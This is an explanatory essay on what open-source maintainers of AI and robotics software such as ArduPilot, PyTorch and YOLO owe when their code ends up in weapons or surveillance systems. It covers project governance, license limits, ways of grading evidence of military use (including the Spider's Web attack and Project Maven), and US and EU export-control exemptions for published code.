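# What open-source maintainers owe when their AI and robotics software is used in weapons or surveillance

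## Who maintains open AI and robotics software, and what they control

ArduPilot, free autopilot software for drones and other unmanned vehicles, began as a hobby project in about 2007. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that Ukraine's security service used it to attack Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the number of aircraft struck at more than 40. ArduPilot's developers had pledged in 2018 not to knowingly support its use in weapons, but its license let Ukraine use it without their permission or help. The attack raises the question of what the developers owed, and to whom, once they learned of it.

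Almost anyone who publishes AI or robotics software can face the same question. Much of this software is open source, meaning its license lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Engineers in hospitals, warehouses, armies and police forces therefore work with the same code. A project's maintainers are the people who can accept changes to it and publish its releases. Anyone who builds on the code is a downstream user, and the maintainers usually don't know who most of those users are.

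### What the software does

A machine-learning framework is a library for building and training neural networks. PyTorch, one of the most widely used, does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, calculates how to change each parameter of a network to reduce its errors, and runs these calculations on graphics chips. Whether the finished network sorts fruit or identifies tanks depends on the data the developer trains it on.

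An object detector is a trained network that takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of detectors that do this in a single pass, fast enough for live video. Developers can retrain a detector on new pictures to detect other kinds of objects.

Robotics middleware connects the separate programs that run a robot. The main example is ROS, the Robot Operating System, now in its second generation. ROS 2's *Basic Concepts* describes an anonymous publish-and-subscribe mechanism. For example, a camera program publishes its images under a name, and any program subscribed to that name receives them, without either program having to identify the other.

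A drone autopilot such as ArduPilot works closer to the hardware. It runs on a small circuit board called a flight controller, where it reads the motion sensors and satellite position and adjusts the motors many times a second to keep the aircraft stable and fly it to the points its operator has set.

The last kind of software runs models that someone else has trained. Llama.cpp, which the programmer Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023, loads a language model's parameters and generates text with them. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, credits it with making it possible to run language models on consumer hardware. Such tools suit open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

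These parts could be combined into a drone that inspects power lines. A detector trained with PyTorch looks for cracked insulators, ROS carries its findings to the navigation program, and ArduPilot flies the aircraft. A strike drone could use much of the same code, with the detector retrained on armored vehicles and an explosive charge added. The maintainers might never notice, because the weapon-specific work can happen outside their projects. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* page notes that a company can run closed code on a second, "companion" computer. A firm that adds targeting this way does not have to change ArduPilot or show anyone its own code.

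### Who maintains it

ArduPilot's developer site describes a mix of volunteer and paid developers. The project also has a steward, an organization that hosts a project or holds its name and money. In *Resolution 2016-05-01.bg.1* (2016), the American non-profit Software in the Public Interest (SPI) invited ArduPilot to become an associated project and recognized the developer Andrew Tridgell as the project's authoritative decision maker, with any successor to be chosen by vote. According to SPI's *Relationship between SPI and associated projects*, SPI does not own, govern or control these projects, which may leave at any time. It accepts donations for them and acts on their requests after checking them against the law and its own charitable purpose. Most of its associated projects are unincorporated groups of individuals.

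ROS has a much more elaborate governance structure. ROS 2's *Project Governance* describes a management committee that reviews and merges code and decides technical direction. Of its 16 members, seven work for Intrinsic, a robotics software company that began inside Alphabet, and two list themselves as independent. A second committee, which includes paying members, oversees the first, and Open Robotics' *Announcing the Open Source Robotics Alliance* states that the foundation's board keeps final oversight of both.

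PyTorch belongs to a foundation too. As of August 2026, PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* listed six projects, including PyTorch and vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once. Seats in PyTorch's technical governance belong to individuals, and none are reserved for companies, so maintainers keep their roles when they change jobs. Llama.cpp's team instead joined the AI company Hugging Face in February 2026.

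These differences determine who can respond when someone objects to a military use. ArduPilot's developers decide among themselves, and the steward can refuse to spend money or sign a contract but cannot give them orders. A ROS maintainer who wanted a policy on weapons would have to win the support of a committee that is overseen by a board and has nearly half its seats held by one company's employees. A firm that pays maintainers' salaries also has a say in how they spend their working hours, whatever the project's governance rules.

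### How code reaches its users

Maintainers keep the official copy of a project in a repository, which records every change and is usually hosted on GitHub. Anyone can copy a public repository with one command, without giving a name. ArduPilot also offers compiled firmware, the program that runs on the flight controller, so users don't have to build it themselves.

Most ROS users get the software as packages, which an installation program downloads along with any other software the packages need. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* counts 984 million package downloads in 2025, and more than 1.3 million distinct internet addresses in October alone. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one laboratory's test servers may fetch the same package every night. The count also leaves out containers, files that pack a program together with everything it needs to run, which many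 ROS users download from a service run by the company Docker. Open Robotics' *2023 ROS Metrics Report* lists more than ten million downloads of the official ROS containers, but Docker could not supply detailed figures in time for that report.

These numbers don't identify anyone. ROS 2's *Metrics* page states that the project does not track its users, and Open Robotics' *2024 ROS Metrics Report* qualifies its count of over 1,250 companies using ROS with the words "that we know of".

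Copies also remain after the maintainers lose interest in them. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, has a copy of ArduPilot's code on its own server. The copy's introduction still places the project under Dronecode, a drone software group at the Linux Foundation, and gives an old address for the repository. The maintainers' later changes reach that copy only if someone at the school fetches them. A copy that people develop independently of the original maintainers is called a fork. Forks are common in open-source work, and a company may keep one for years just to support its own hardware.

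### Open-source licenses and clause 6

Copyright law gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy and change it. An open-source license gives everyone permission to do both in advance, on stated conditions. The usual test of whether a license qualifies is *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), ten criteria from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves such licenses. Under clause 7, a person who receives the code third-hand has the same rights as the first recipient, without signing anything. ArduPilot's developers tell companies that they may use the code "without any authorization or involvement from our team".

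Permissive licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and the BSD family, allow a company to build the code into a closed product. Copyleft licenses, chiefly the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who passes on a changed version to provide its source code on the same terms. ArduPilot uses version 3 of the GPL. Users of QGroundControl, a program for planning and monitoring drone flights, may choose between Apache 2.0 and the GPL, according to its *Licences* page.

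Copyleft licenses do not restrict what software is used for. They require people to share source code only when they pass on a copy, so a military unit that modifies ArduPilot and flies the result itself does not have to give anyone the source code. A contractor that sells the unit drones running ArduPilot has to provide the source code to the unit.

Clause 6 of the Open Source Definition rules out license terms that ban use in weapons or surveillance. A license may not bar anyone "from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research, and warfare and surveillance are also fields of endeavor. Such a ban is called a field-of-use restriction. Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about a proposed license that would prohibit hacking, stating that licenses with such restrictions do not win approval as open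 source.

A license also cannot exclude particular users, because clause 5 of the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups. It may remind people of export law but cannot include export restrictions in its own terms. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition, gave an example of what clause 5 forbids in a 1999 essay published by O'Reilly. The University of California, Berkeley had barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. After apartheid ended, people who had acquired the program under that license still had to include the ban in every version they derived from it.

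The Open Source Initiative says clause 6 is meant to stop license terms that shut businesses out. Perens also had politics in mind, and insisted that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organization must both be able to use the same program. Critics of military use disagree that this neutrality should extend to weapons.

The Open Source Definition's clause against restricting fields of endeavor only sets a condition for calling a license open source. A maintainer may lawfully publish code under terms that forbid military use, as long as nobody calls the result open source. The clause also applies only to licenses, and nothing in the definition obliges a maintainer to answer an arms manufacturer's questions, merge its changes, accept its money or publish another version.

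### What a maintainer controls

| Matter | What the maintainer decides | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| License of future versions | The terms for new code, subject to the rights of other contributors | The terms of versions already public |
| Accepted changes | Which code enters the official repository | What others add to their own copies |
| Support | Whose questions to answer and which faults to fix | Help from other users or paid consultants |
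| Project name | Who may sell products under it, if the project holds a trademark | Sale of the same code under another name |
| Funding | Which money to take and which work to pay for | What companies spend on their own versions |
| Release | Whether, when and where to publish the next version | Recall of earlier versions |
| Copies already taken | Nothing | Where they are and who runs them |
| Forks | Nothing, apart from enforcing the license | Their direction, features and customers |
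| Users' conduct | Nothing, apart from enforcing the license | What people do with the software |

Changing the license is difficult because contributors normally keep the copyright in their code, and the GPL does not allow one person to add new restrictions to another's code. To add a ban on weapons, ArduPilot's maintainers would need the consent of every contributor whose code remains in the program, or they would have to replace that code. The old versions would still be available. Permissions under both GPL version 3 and Apache 2.0 are irrevocable for users who follow the license conditions.

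Maintainers can withhold their project's name more easily than its code. Software in the Public Interest owns "ArduPilot" as a registered trademark in the United States, and the project manages it. In their guidance on the name, ArduPilot's developers ask, among other things, that a product bearing it be "not intended to cause harm to people or property". An arms maker can comply by leaving the name off its product.

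Maintainers' control over contributions, support, and funding is similarly limited. ArduPilot's (2018) code of conduct counts changing the software to support weaponization as unacceptable behavior, and it gives maintainers the right to reject such code and ban the person who sent it. Those powers matter to people who want something from the project, such as a place on the team or official adoption of their changes, but not to an engineer who downloads the firmware and never writes to the forum. Under the rules in ArduPilot's *Funding Committee*, anyone may propose work for the project to pay for, and the project can turn a proposal down, but the proposer can still find another sponsor and do the work in a fork.

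A maintainer's influence over a user depends heavily on how much that user needs the next version. A company that sells drones for years and relies on the project's fixes has reason to care what the maintainers think, but a workshop that needs one working release for one operation has almost no reason to.

### Dual use, weaponization and other military use

People often call such software "dual use", a phrase with two senses. In export control and arms control, it usually means technology with both civilian and military uses. The broader sense covers anything with a beneficial purpose that others can use to cause harm, whether or not an army is involved. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) set out both senses in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* and adopt the broad one. Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin studies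 military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

The choice between the narrow and broad senses of "dual use" changes what counts as a problem. ArduPilot is dual use in the narrow sense if an army can use it, whether or not the army does anything wrong. A face-recognition program that police use to follow dissidents might have no military use, so only the broad sense captures what is troubling about it.

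Military use includes moving supplies, mapping terrain, training pilots and disposing of bombs, and software can help with any of these without injuring anyone. Weaponization is narrower and means building the software into a system meant to injure people or destroy property. Righetti and Boulanin, who stress that military use is not necessarily misuse, give examples of military use with and without weaponization. ROS-M, a military counterpart of ROS, supports the development of robotic systems for armed forces in general. Ukrainian manufacturers now build Betaflight, an open-source flight controller for small multi-rotor drones, into drones that explode on their targets, which is clearly weaponization. Whether a weapon is justified is a separate question, since a drone that rams incoming attack drones to protect a city is a weapon too.

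A reconnaissance drone that finds targets for artillery carries no explosive and is, on its own, a surveillance device, but together with the gun it is part of a weapon. A maintainer who promises to have nothing to do with weapons has to decide whether the promise covers such a drone. Developers who take ArduPilot's pledge promise to find out the intent of work they take on where a vehicle may become a weapon. They also promise not to assist projects in which the autopilot would control human lives, as in an aircraft with people aboard. The pledge has no rule on surveillance, so a developer could help a border force film migrants from the air without breaking either promise.

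## Establishing whether and how the code is being used

Maintainers often first hear of military use from someone who suspects it and has seen a picture. In an ArduPilot forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user reported seeing images every day of military drones, especially in the Middle East. The images showed Cube or Pixhawk flight controllers, or Mission Planner, the ground program ArduPilot users run to plan and monitor flights. A developer replied that this was regrettable and pointed to the project's code of conduct. The user may well have been right, but Cube and Pixhawk boards can also run PX4, another open-source autopilot, so a photograph of the board does not show whether ArduPilot was flying the drone.

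Before deciding how to respond, a maintainer needs to know whether the project's code is in the weapon or surveillance system. If it is, the maintainer next needs to find out what the code does there and how easily the user could have used something else.

### Collecting and grading the evidence

A news article about a drone usually relies on a video, a photograph of wreckage or an official's statement. The maintainer should find that original and save a copy with its date and publisher, because posts disappear. Maintainers are well placed to interpret this material because they know their software's screens, error messages, file names and version numbers. *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* (2024), by the investigative group Bellingcat, shows how a small detail can help date software. The drone maker DJI removed a yellow binoculars icon from its app in an update of 31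 May 2022, so a screenshot with the icon comes from an older version.

Product and procurement documents can also show who uses the code. Permissive licenses require companies to reproduce the copyright notice, so many products list their open-source components in a manual or settings menu. Tender documents and contract awards sometimes name the software an agency wants. A maintainer can also write to the company and ask which version it uses, whether it has changed the code and what the product is for. A failure to reply doesn't prove anything, since arms makers have many reasons not to answer.

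| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own statement, including footage or documents the user released | That the user has the code, and sometimes what it does | The user may boast, or leave out the harmful part |
| Procurement record | That an agency ordered or paid for a system containing the code | The agency may never have put the system into service |
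| Physical examination of a recovered device | What was on the device when its owner lost it | Examiners may find only hardware, and often belong to one side of a war |
| Press report | That journalists had sources they trusted | The sources may be anonymous, and outlets repeat one another |
| Rumor, such as an unsourced post | That the question is worth asking | Anyone can start one |

The table lists evidence roughly from strong to weak, but the order is not fixed. A program copied from a captured drone is better evidence than a minister's mention of "AI" in a speech. It also helps to grade each claim separately, because the same footage can leave little doubt that a program was present but provide almost no evidence of who aimed the weapon.

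Reports that rely on the same source count as one. For example, Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* (2025) credits 404 Media for the news that Ukraine's drones used ArduPilot, so the two articles are one source on that point. The maintainer should record the result, its date, the grade of each claim and what would change the assessment, since better evidence may turn up months later.

### What the code does, and whether the user could replace it

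Code can contribute to a weapon or surveillance system to one of three degrees. A general library is one package among hundreds and does a job with no particular connection to weapons, such as multiplying arrays or compressing files. A main component is essential to the system but is used as published. A weapon-specific feature is code written or adapted for the weapon, such as a routine that releases a bomb or a detector retrained to find tanks.

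The degree of the maintainers' contribution depends on who did the work as well as on what the code does. If an arms maker adds a bomb-release routine to its own fork, the arms maker wrote the weapon-specific feature and the original maintainers supplied a main component. If the maintainers merge that routine into the official version, or help the company get it working, they have contributed to the feature.

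To judge replaceability, a maintainer can ask what would stop working without the code, what alternatives exist and how long a competent team would need to switch. An essential component may still be easy to replace. Every drone of this kind needs flight-control software, but its builder may have several programs to choose from. Even then, switching takes work. Righetti and Boulanin point out that a mature software package is closer to "misuse ready" than a theoretical paper is, and that even skilled engineers can fail to get untested, undocumented code working. A user who leaves a popular project would also have to replace years of other people's testing and documentation.

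### Operation Spider's Web

Spider's Web, the Ukrainian attack of 1 June 2025 on Russian air bases, is the best-documented case for any of these projects, mainly because the attackers published pictures of it. In *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the defense intelligence company Janes identified Mission Planner in the control footage and noted that the screen showed a pre-programmed route. Mission Planner is ArduPilot's own ground control program, so the drones were very probably running ArduPilot. But the footage shows the software on the operator's computer, not on the drones, so only a copy of the firmware from one of the drones would remove the remaining doubt.

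Two of ArduPilot's founders reacted publicly. Chris Anderson commented on LinkedIn beneath footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," 404 Media reported. Jason Short wrote on X that he would "not in a million years" have predicted the outcome, and that he had just wanted to make flying robots (Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*). Both men knew the software well, so it matters that they found the identification credible. But their posts add little as evidence, because they were responding to public news and neither claimed inside knowledge. They also did not speak for the project, whose developers had settled their stance on weapons by a vote years earlier.

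Janes suggests that the pilots may have been in Ukraine, since Mission Planner can pass flight data over mobile phone networks. They probably took manual control near the targets. Ukraine's security service said that drones which lost contact with their pilots continued by themselves, "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that the warhead went off automatically on reaching the target. Following a stored route without a radio link is an ordinary autopilot function that hobbyists also use. Recognizing an aircraft would need other software, which public evidence does not identify. Scroll.media also reports claims from Russian Telegram channels that the drones carried modems attached to Raspberry Pi computers. This is plausible, but it will remain unconfirmed until someone produces one of the drones.

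On this evidence, ArduPilot was a main component of the attack, but nothing indicates that its maintainers wrote anything for it. Ukraine could probably have replaced ArduPilot, since PX4 does much the same job and the planners had 18 months. Switching would have taken some time and left them less confident in the result, so ArduPilot did contribute, though much less than if the attack had been impossible without it.

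The number of drones is less certain than the software they ran. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke of 117 drones, each with its own operator. The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* reports that the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said in an interview that Ukraine had delivered 150. The difference may be drones that never took off, since Janes notes that the munitions meant for a fifth base, Ukrainka, exploded on the way.

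Estimates of the damage differ more widely:

- The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* claims 41 aircraft hit, most of them beyond repair.
- A senior NATO official put the total at 40 damaged, of which 10 to 13 were total losses, in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025).
- US officials told Reuters that Ukraine had struck up to 20 and destroyed about 10, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Reuters: Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers* (2025).
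- Satellite images confirm 13 destroyed at two of the bases, according to Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web* (2025).
- Janes matched video against satellite images and found 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.

The counts of destroyed aircraft are close together, except for Ukraine's. Most of the disagreement is over aircraft that drones hit but did not destroy, and that damage may not be visible in satellite images. Scroll.media's article first reports 41 aircraft struck, then a few lines later 41 destroyed. Short posted that half of Russia's strategic bomber fleet was gone. A maintainer commenting publicly on the attack would do better to attribute the figure of 41 to Ukraine and give the image-based counts beside it.

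### TensorFlow in Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to detect vehicles and other objects in drone video automatically, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. In 2018, Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Google was involved. They first relied on anonymous sources who described an argument inside the company. Google then confirmed that it was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" (programming interfaces to its machine-learning framework) for object recognition on unclassified data. The Pentagon refused to discuss contract details, so the article had no procurement record to draw on.

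Google's confirmation is strong evidence that Maven had TensorFlow, since Google both published the framework and supplied it to the project. It is weaker evidence of what the software was used for. Google said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only", but it was then facing a staff revolt and had every reason to describe the work as mildly as possible. Human review also does not rule out offensive use, since a person may review a flagged image and then order a strike. Conger and Cameron wrote that the military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December.

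Maven is also a documented surveillance case. According to the article, the system could detect objects in as many as 38 categories and let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went from different places. Google's statement covers only object recognition. There is therefore good evidence that TensorFlow was part of a surveillance system, but the evidence that it helped track particular people is a press report about the whole system.

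TensorFlow was a general library in this case, and the Pentagon had alternatives, including PyTorch. Google went beyond contributing to the library by working with the military on a military project. A volunteer who had once fixed a rounding error in TensorFlow contributed only to the library, so contributors to the same software can be in quite different positions.

Surveillance software rarely leaves wreckage to examine. A maintainer who hears that a police force or border agency uses their face-recognition library will depend mostly on the agency's statements, tender documents, license notices and leaks. Procurement records are a sensible place to start because public bodies often have to publish their tenders.

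### Betaflight and YOLO in attack drones

Betaflight runs on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and fast quadcopters that a pilot flies through a headset showing the onboard camera's view. It turns the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds and keeps the aircraft steady. Righetti and Boulanin take their statement about its use in Ukrainian attack drones from another source, which a maintainer should look up. Combat video is more direct evidence. Soldiers publish a lot of FPV footage, and Bellingcat lists Betaflight's built-in display, which lays battery and signal readings over the picture, among the most common in FPV footage.

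The Russian side is less clear. A drone technician told the state news agency TASS that the flight-controller firmware on Russian FPV drones was "our own development" (*All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware*). But www1.ru's *Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* (2026) describes a drone setup program that Russian developers made with a military unit called Hugin. The program is a configurator for Betaflight and also works with a firmware called TBF. The name and the shared configurator suggest that TBF is a fork of Betaflight with Russian changes, in which case both accounts could be partly true. Confirming this would require a copy of TBF.

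Betaflight is a main component of both armies' drones, and the pilot does the aiming. YOLO detectors take over part of the aiming. Pilots at the Ukrainian company Odd Systems use a targeting approach called YOLO, with image recognition linked to an autopilot program that carries out the attack, according to *He Made a Gadget to Amuse Pets. Then He Turned to Killer Drones* (2026). This press report is better evidence than most because it names the company, but it doesn't identify the code. Several groups publish detectors under the YOLO name, and each could reasonably assume that the drones use someone else's.

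In *开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机”* (2026), the Chinese aviation newspaper 中国航空报 (China Aviation News) makes the broader claim that AI drones on both sides of the Russia-Ukraine war mainly use lightweight detectors of the YOLO type. The hardware it lists, such as Nvidia's Jetson modules and the Raspberry Pi, is cheap and easy to buy. That makes the claim plausible, but any of those computers could run a different detector.

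Better evidence exists for a Russian Molniya-type drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin module in wreckage from that strike and others on the city, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which drew on reporting by The New York Times. They could read the stored terrain images and the code that selected objects to attack, probably propane tanks in this case. This physical examination was unusually informative, though the examiners belonged to one of the warring sides. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had called the chip's presence speculation because no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed it.

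Even if investigators could read the targeting code, a YOLO maintainer could check it for a match only if they published enough detail, such as file names or the structure of the network. Earlier teardowns gave less detail. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports Ukrainian intelligence findings that Russia's V2U drone has a Chinese minicomputer built around the same Nvidia module, but the hardware alone doesn't show which detector the drone ran.

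If these drones run a YOLO program, its developers supplied a main component, but others did the weapon-specific work. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small recognition models that Ukrainian companies can quickly retrain as conditions change, using images from their own battlefield operations, social media or a military dataset. Training on those images turns a general detector into one that finds armored vehicles. The underlying program is fairly easy to replace, but the images are much harder to get.

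### How attribution goes wrong

The most common mistake is to infer software from hardware. 中国航空报 reports that wreckage of the FP-1, a long-range Ukrainian attack drone, contained a Cube flight controller, and infers that the drone may run ArduPilot. The same article explains that the Cube also runs PX4, and that Ukrainian makers may combine it with software of their own. The guess is reasonable, because the article also says that trade journalists found ArduPilot on the FP-5 cruise missile from the Ukrainian company Fire Point, but the Cube alone does not confirm it. In March 2026 investigators found a Cube in a Russian attack drone, the Klyn, and the same reasoning would suggest that both armies use ArduPilot.

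Screenshots mislead in a similar way. Bellingcat examined video from the R-18, a Ukrainian bomber drone with eight rotors, and concluded that its overlay probably came from MW OSD, an open-source display program. MW OSD works with many flight controllers, so recognizing its overlay doesn't identify the drone's autopilot.

A video can also lead people to link a company to a weapon without any analysis. In June 2023, after a clip from a conflict zone led people to suspect that its products were involved, the drone maker iFlight (2023) said that it made drones for civilian use and did not sell to countries at war. This sales policy does not settle whether its products were used, because a buyer in a third country could have resold the drone, and parts from one maker often end up in another's aircraft.

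A maintainer who searches only for the project's name will miss renamed copies. According to Bellingcat, Russians put the brand name "Patriot" on a drone from the Chinese company Autel to make their own industry look stronger, and software is even easier to rename. Distinctive error messages, default settings and old spelling mistakes make better search terms because they tend to survive a change of name.

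Forks can also get maintainers blamed for work they didn't do. If an arms maker adds automatic targeting to its own copy and leaves the original start-up message in place, anyone who examines the drone will see the project's name beside the targeting code. Finding a copy of the code doesn't prove that anyone has used it, either. The copy of ArduPilot on the Naval Postgraduate School's server shows that someone there once fetched it, but not whether it has ever flown.

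When investigators or the user provide enough of the code, the maintainers can compare it with the dated history in the project's repository. The comparison will show roughly when the copy split off, which parts are identical and which the user added. If nothing in the project's history matches the targeting code, that is good evidence that it came from somewhere else. If something does match, the repository also records who wrote and accepted it.

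## Checking export controls and sanctions

Some laws apply to maintainers only once they know who uses their code and for what. For example, US rules forbid Americans from giving foreign militaries certain kinds of help if they know whom the help will benefit, and being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. A maintainer who has traced a fork to an army should therefore check the law before writing to anyone about it. Maintainers may usually keep publishing code no matter who downloads it, but dealing privately with a particular user is much riskier.

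### How the controls work

Export controls require a government permit before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country. Governments call this permit an export license, which is unrelated to a software license. Some controls apply to items listed by their technical features. Others, known as end-use controls, can apply to almost any item if the exporter knows it is intended for a particular kind of user or purpose. Sanctions are a separate body of law that forbids dealings with named people, companies or whole countries, largely regardless of an item's technical features.

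Three US departments run export controls and sanctions, according to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025). The State Department controls weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls commercial items that also have military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions. Anyone who willfully breaks any of these rules can face up to 20 years in prison, and OFAC can fine people who break its rules unknowingly.

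The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets common rules for dual-use items in the narrow sense, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. National authorities issue the permits, and each member state controls weapons under its own law. The US and EU lists both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries agree on what to control.

Putting software online can be an export. The EU regulation's definition includes "making available in an electronic form" to anyone outside the EU's customs territory, so it covers a download page in Berlin that a person in Brazil can open. Without an exemption, a project whose code matched an entry on the control list would need a permit for every release.

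Each maintainer is subject to the law of the country they live in, and Americans are also subject to US law when abroad. ArduPilot has a steward incorporated in the United States and developers in other countries, so something that is legal for one developer may be illegal for another.

### The exemption for published code

The Commerce Department's test is in *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Unclassified software is "published" once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to the public is enough. Published software is not "subject to the EAR", so neither the control list nor the end-use controls for exported items apply to it. PyTorch's maintainers therefore need no export license when an arms factory in a hostile country downloads it, even if they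 know about the download.

Encryption code has its own rule, which matters because so much software contains some. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available encryption source code is also "not subject to the EAR". The developer has to email the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly an algorithm that nobody has published and no standards body has approved. Some of the Bureau's guidance still lists the email as a condition for all such code, as earlier versions of the rule did. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) extended the favorable treatment to programs compiled from public source code and given away free, and section 734.7 now covers them.

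The arms regulations have a similar exemption with an older definition. In the Code of Federal Regulations, § 125.1 excludes information in the public domain from those controls. *§ 120.34 Public domain* defines it as information "which is published and which is generally accessible or available to the public" through a closed list of channels. The list includes newsstands, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States, but not the internet. It also includes release in any form, but only after approval by the relevant government agency.

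According to the Export Law Blog, the State Department held that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain because the definition did not mention the internet. The blog ridiculed this view, noting that the definition does include information available at libraries. The University of Washington's compliance page for staff, *Public Domain (ITAR)*, reads the definition more generously and counts a website as public domain if it has no access controls, but that reading doesn't bind the State Department.

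The disagreement does not affect most maintainers, because a general library such as PyTorch is not on the Munitions List. It matters for weapon-specific code, because software directly related to a listed weapon is "technical data" under the arms regulations. A project that merged a bomb-release routine for a military drone could not safely assume that posting the code made it exempt.

The General Software Note in the Wassenaar lists exempts software "in the public domain" from control. The agreement defines this as software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination" and adds that copyright does not count as a restriction. The EU copied the note and the definition into its own list. *EU Export Control Regime and Free Software* (Ku and Lasota 2019), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, concludes that software whose source is publicly available is not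 subject to EU export control. The copyright point is important to this conclusion because an open-source license is a set of copyright conditions.

Their guide's caveat that the public-domain exemption does not extend to cryptography looks too broad. The note itself excludes cryptography only from the separate exemption for software sold at retail. A project with unusual encryption would still do well to ask its national authority, as Ku and Lasota advise, because the authority's reading is what counts.

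The Software Note takes published code off the EU's list, but Article 4 of the regulation controls unlisted items when an exporter knows, or an authority has warned, that they are meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Read literally, Article 4 could apply to public code as well. That reading would be hard to apply to a download page, where nobody sends anything to anyone in particular, and it conflicts with Ku and Lasota's view. But a maintainer who receives a formal warning from an authority should not treat the Software Note as a reason to ignore it.

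### Where the exemption came from

Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs opened a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition without a license. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could buy, mail overseas and scan back into a computer. The government dropped the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or saying whether the release had been legal.

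Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption program he called Snuffle. Officials told him he did, and he sued in 1995. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one, that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court then withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

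Another appeals court issued the ruling that survived. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government may still regulate code, but a court must weigh the government's interest in controlling what the code does when somebody runs it. The judges sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed export rules, so no appeals court ever applied this test to the old ones.

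The encryption rule still opens with the government's argument that the bureau controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any informational value it may have. The exemption for published code is thus a policy that the Commerce Department adopted under pressure in court. Commerce could narrow the exemption by issuing a new rule, and anyone who wanted to stop that would have to win the speech argument again, for code that may be much closer to a weapon than Snuffle was.

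### Gun files

The Commerce Department has already narrowed the exemption once, for guns. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. People had downloaded the files about 100,000 times by the time the State Department told the company to take them down under the arms regulations. Defense Distributed sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules during the case, mainly because of the risk to national security, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states persuaded a judge to block the change hours before it was due to take effect.

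In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's control to Commerce's, where the files would have counted as published and so exempt. Commerce therefore added an exception to section 734.7. Software for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays controlled if someone posts it online in a form that is "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool" or a 3D printer. The states sued again, but an appeals court let the transfer go ahead in 2021.

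The exception for gun files is still in force. In 2025 Commerce rescinded a stricter 2024 rule on gun exports, which put those controls roughly back where they had been at the end of Donald Trump's first term, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025). The exception predates the 2024 rule and remained in the regulation's text in August 2026. States have also set their own rules, and New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute such files to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer.

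The exception covers only files that are ready to feed into a machine to produce a firearm, so it excludes drawings of guns and essays on how to design them. It also excludes drone and AI projects, because neither an autopilot nor an object detector produces a firearm. Commerce could use it as a model for a similar exception, perhaps for detectors already trained to recognize military vehicles.

### Private help and unreleased builds

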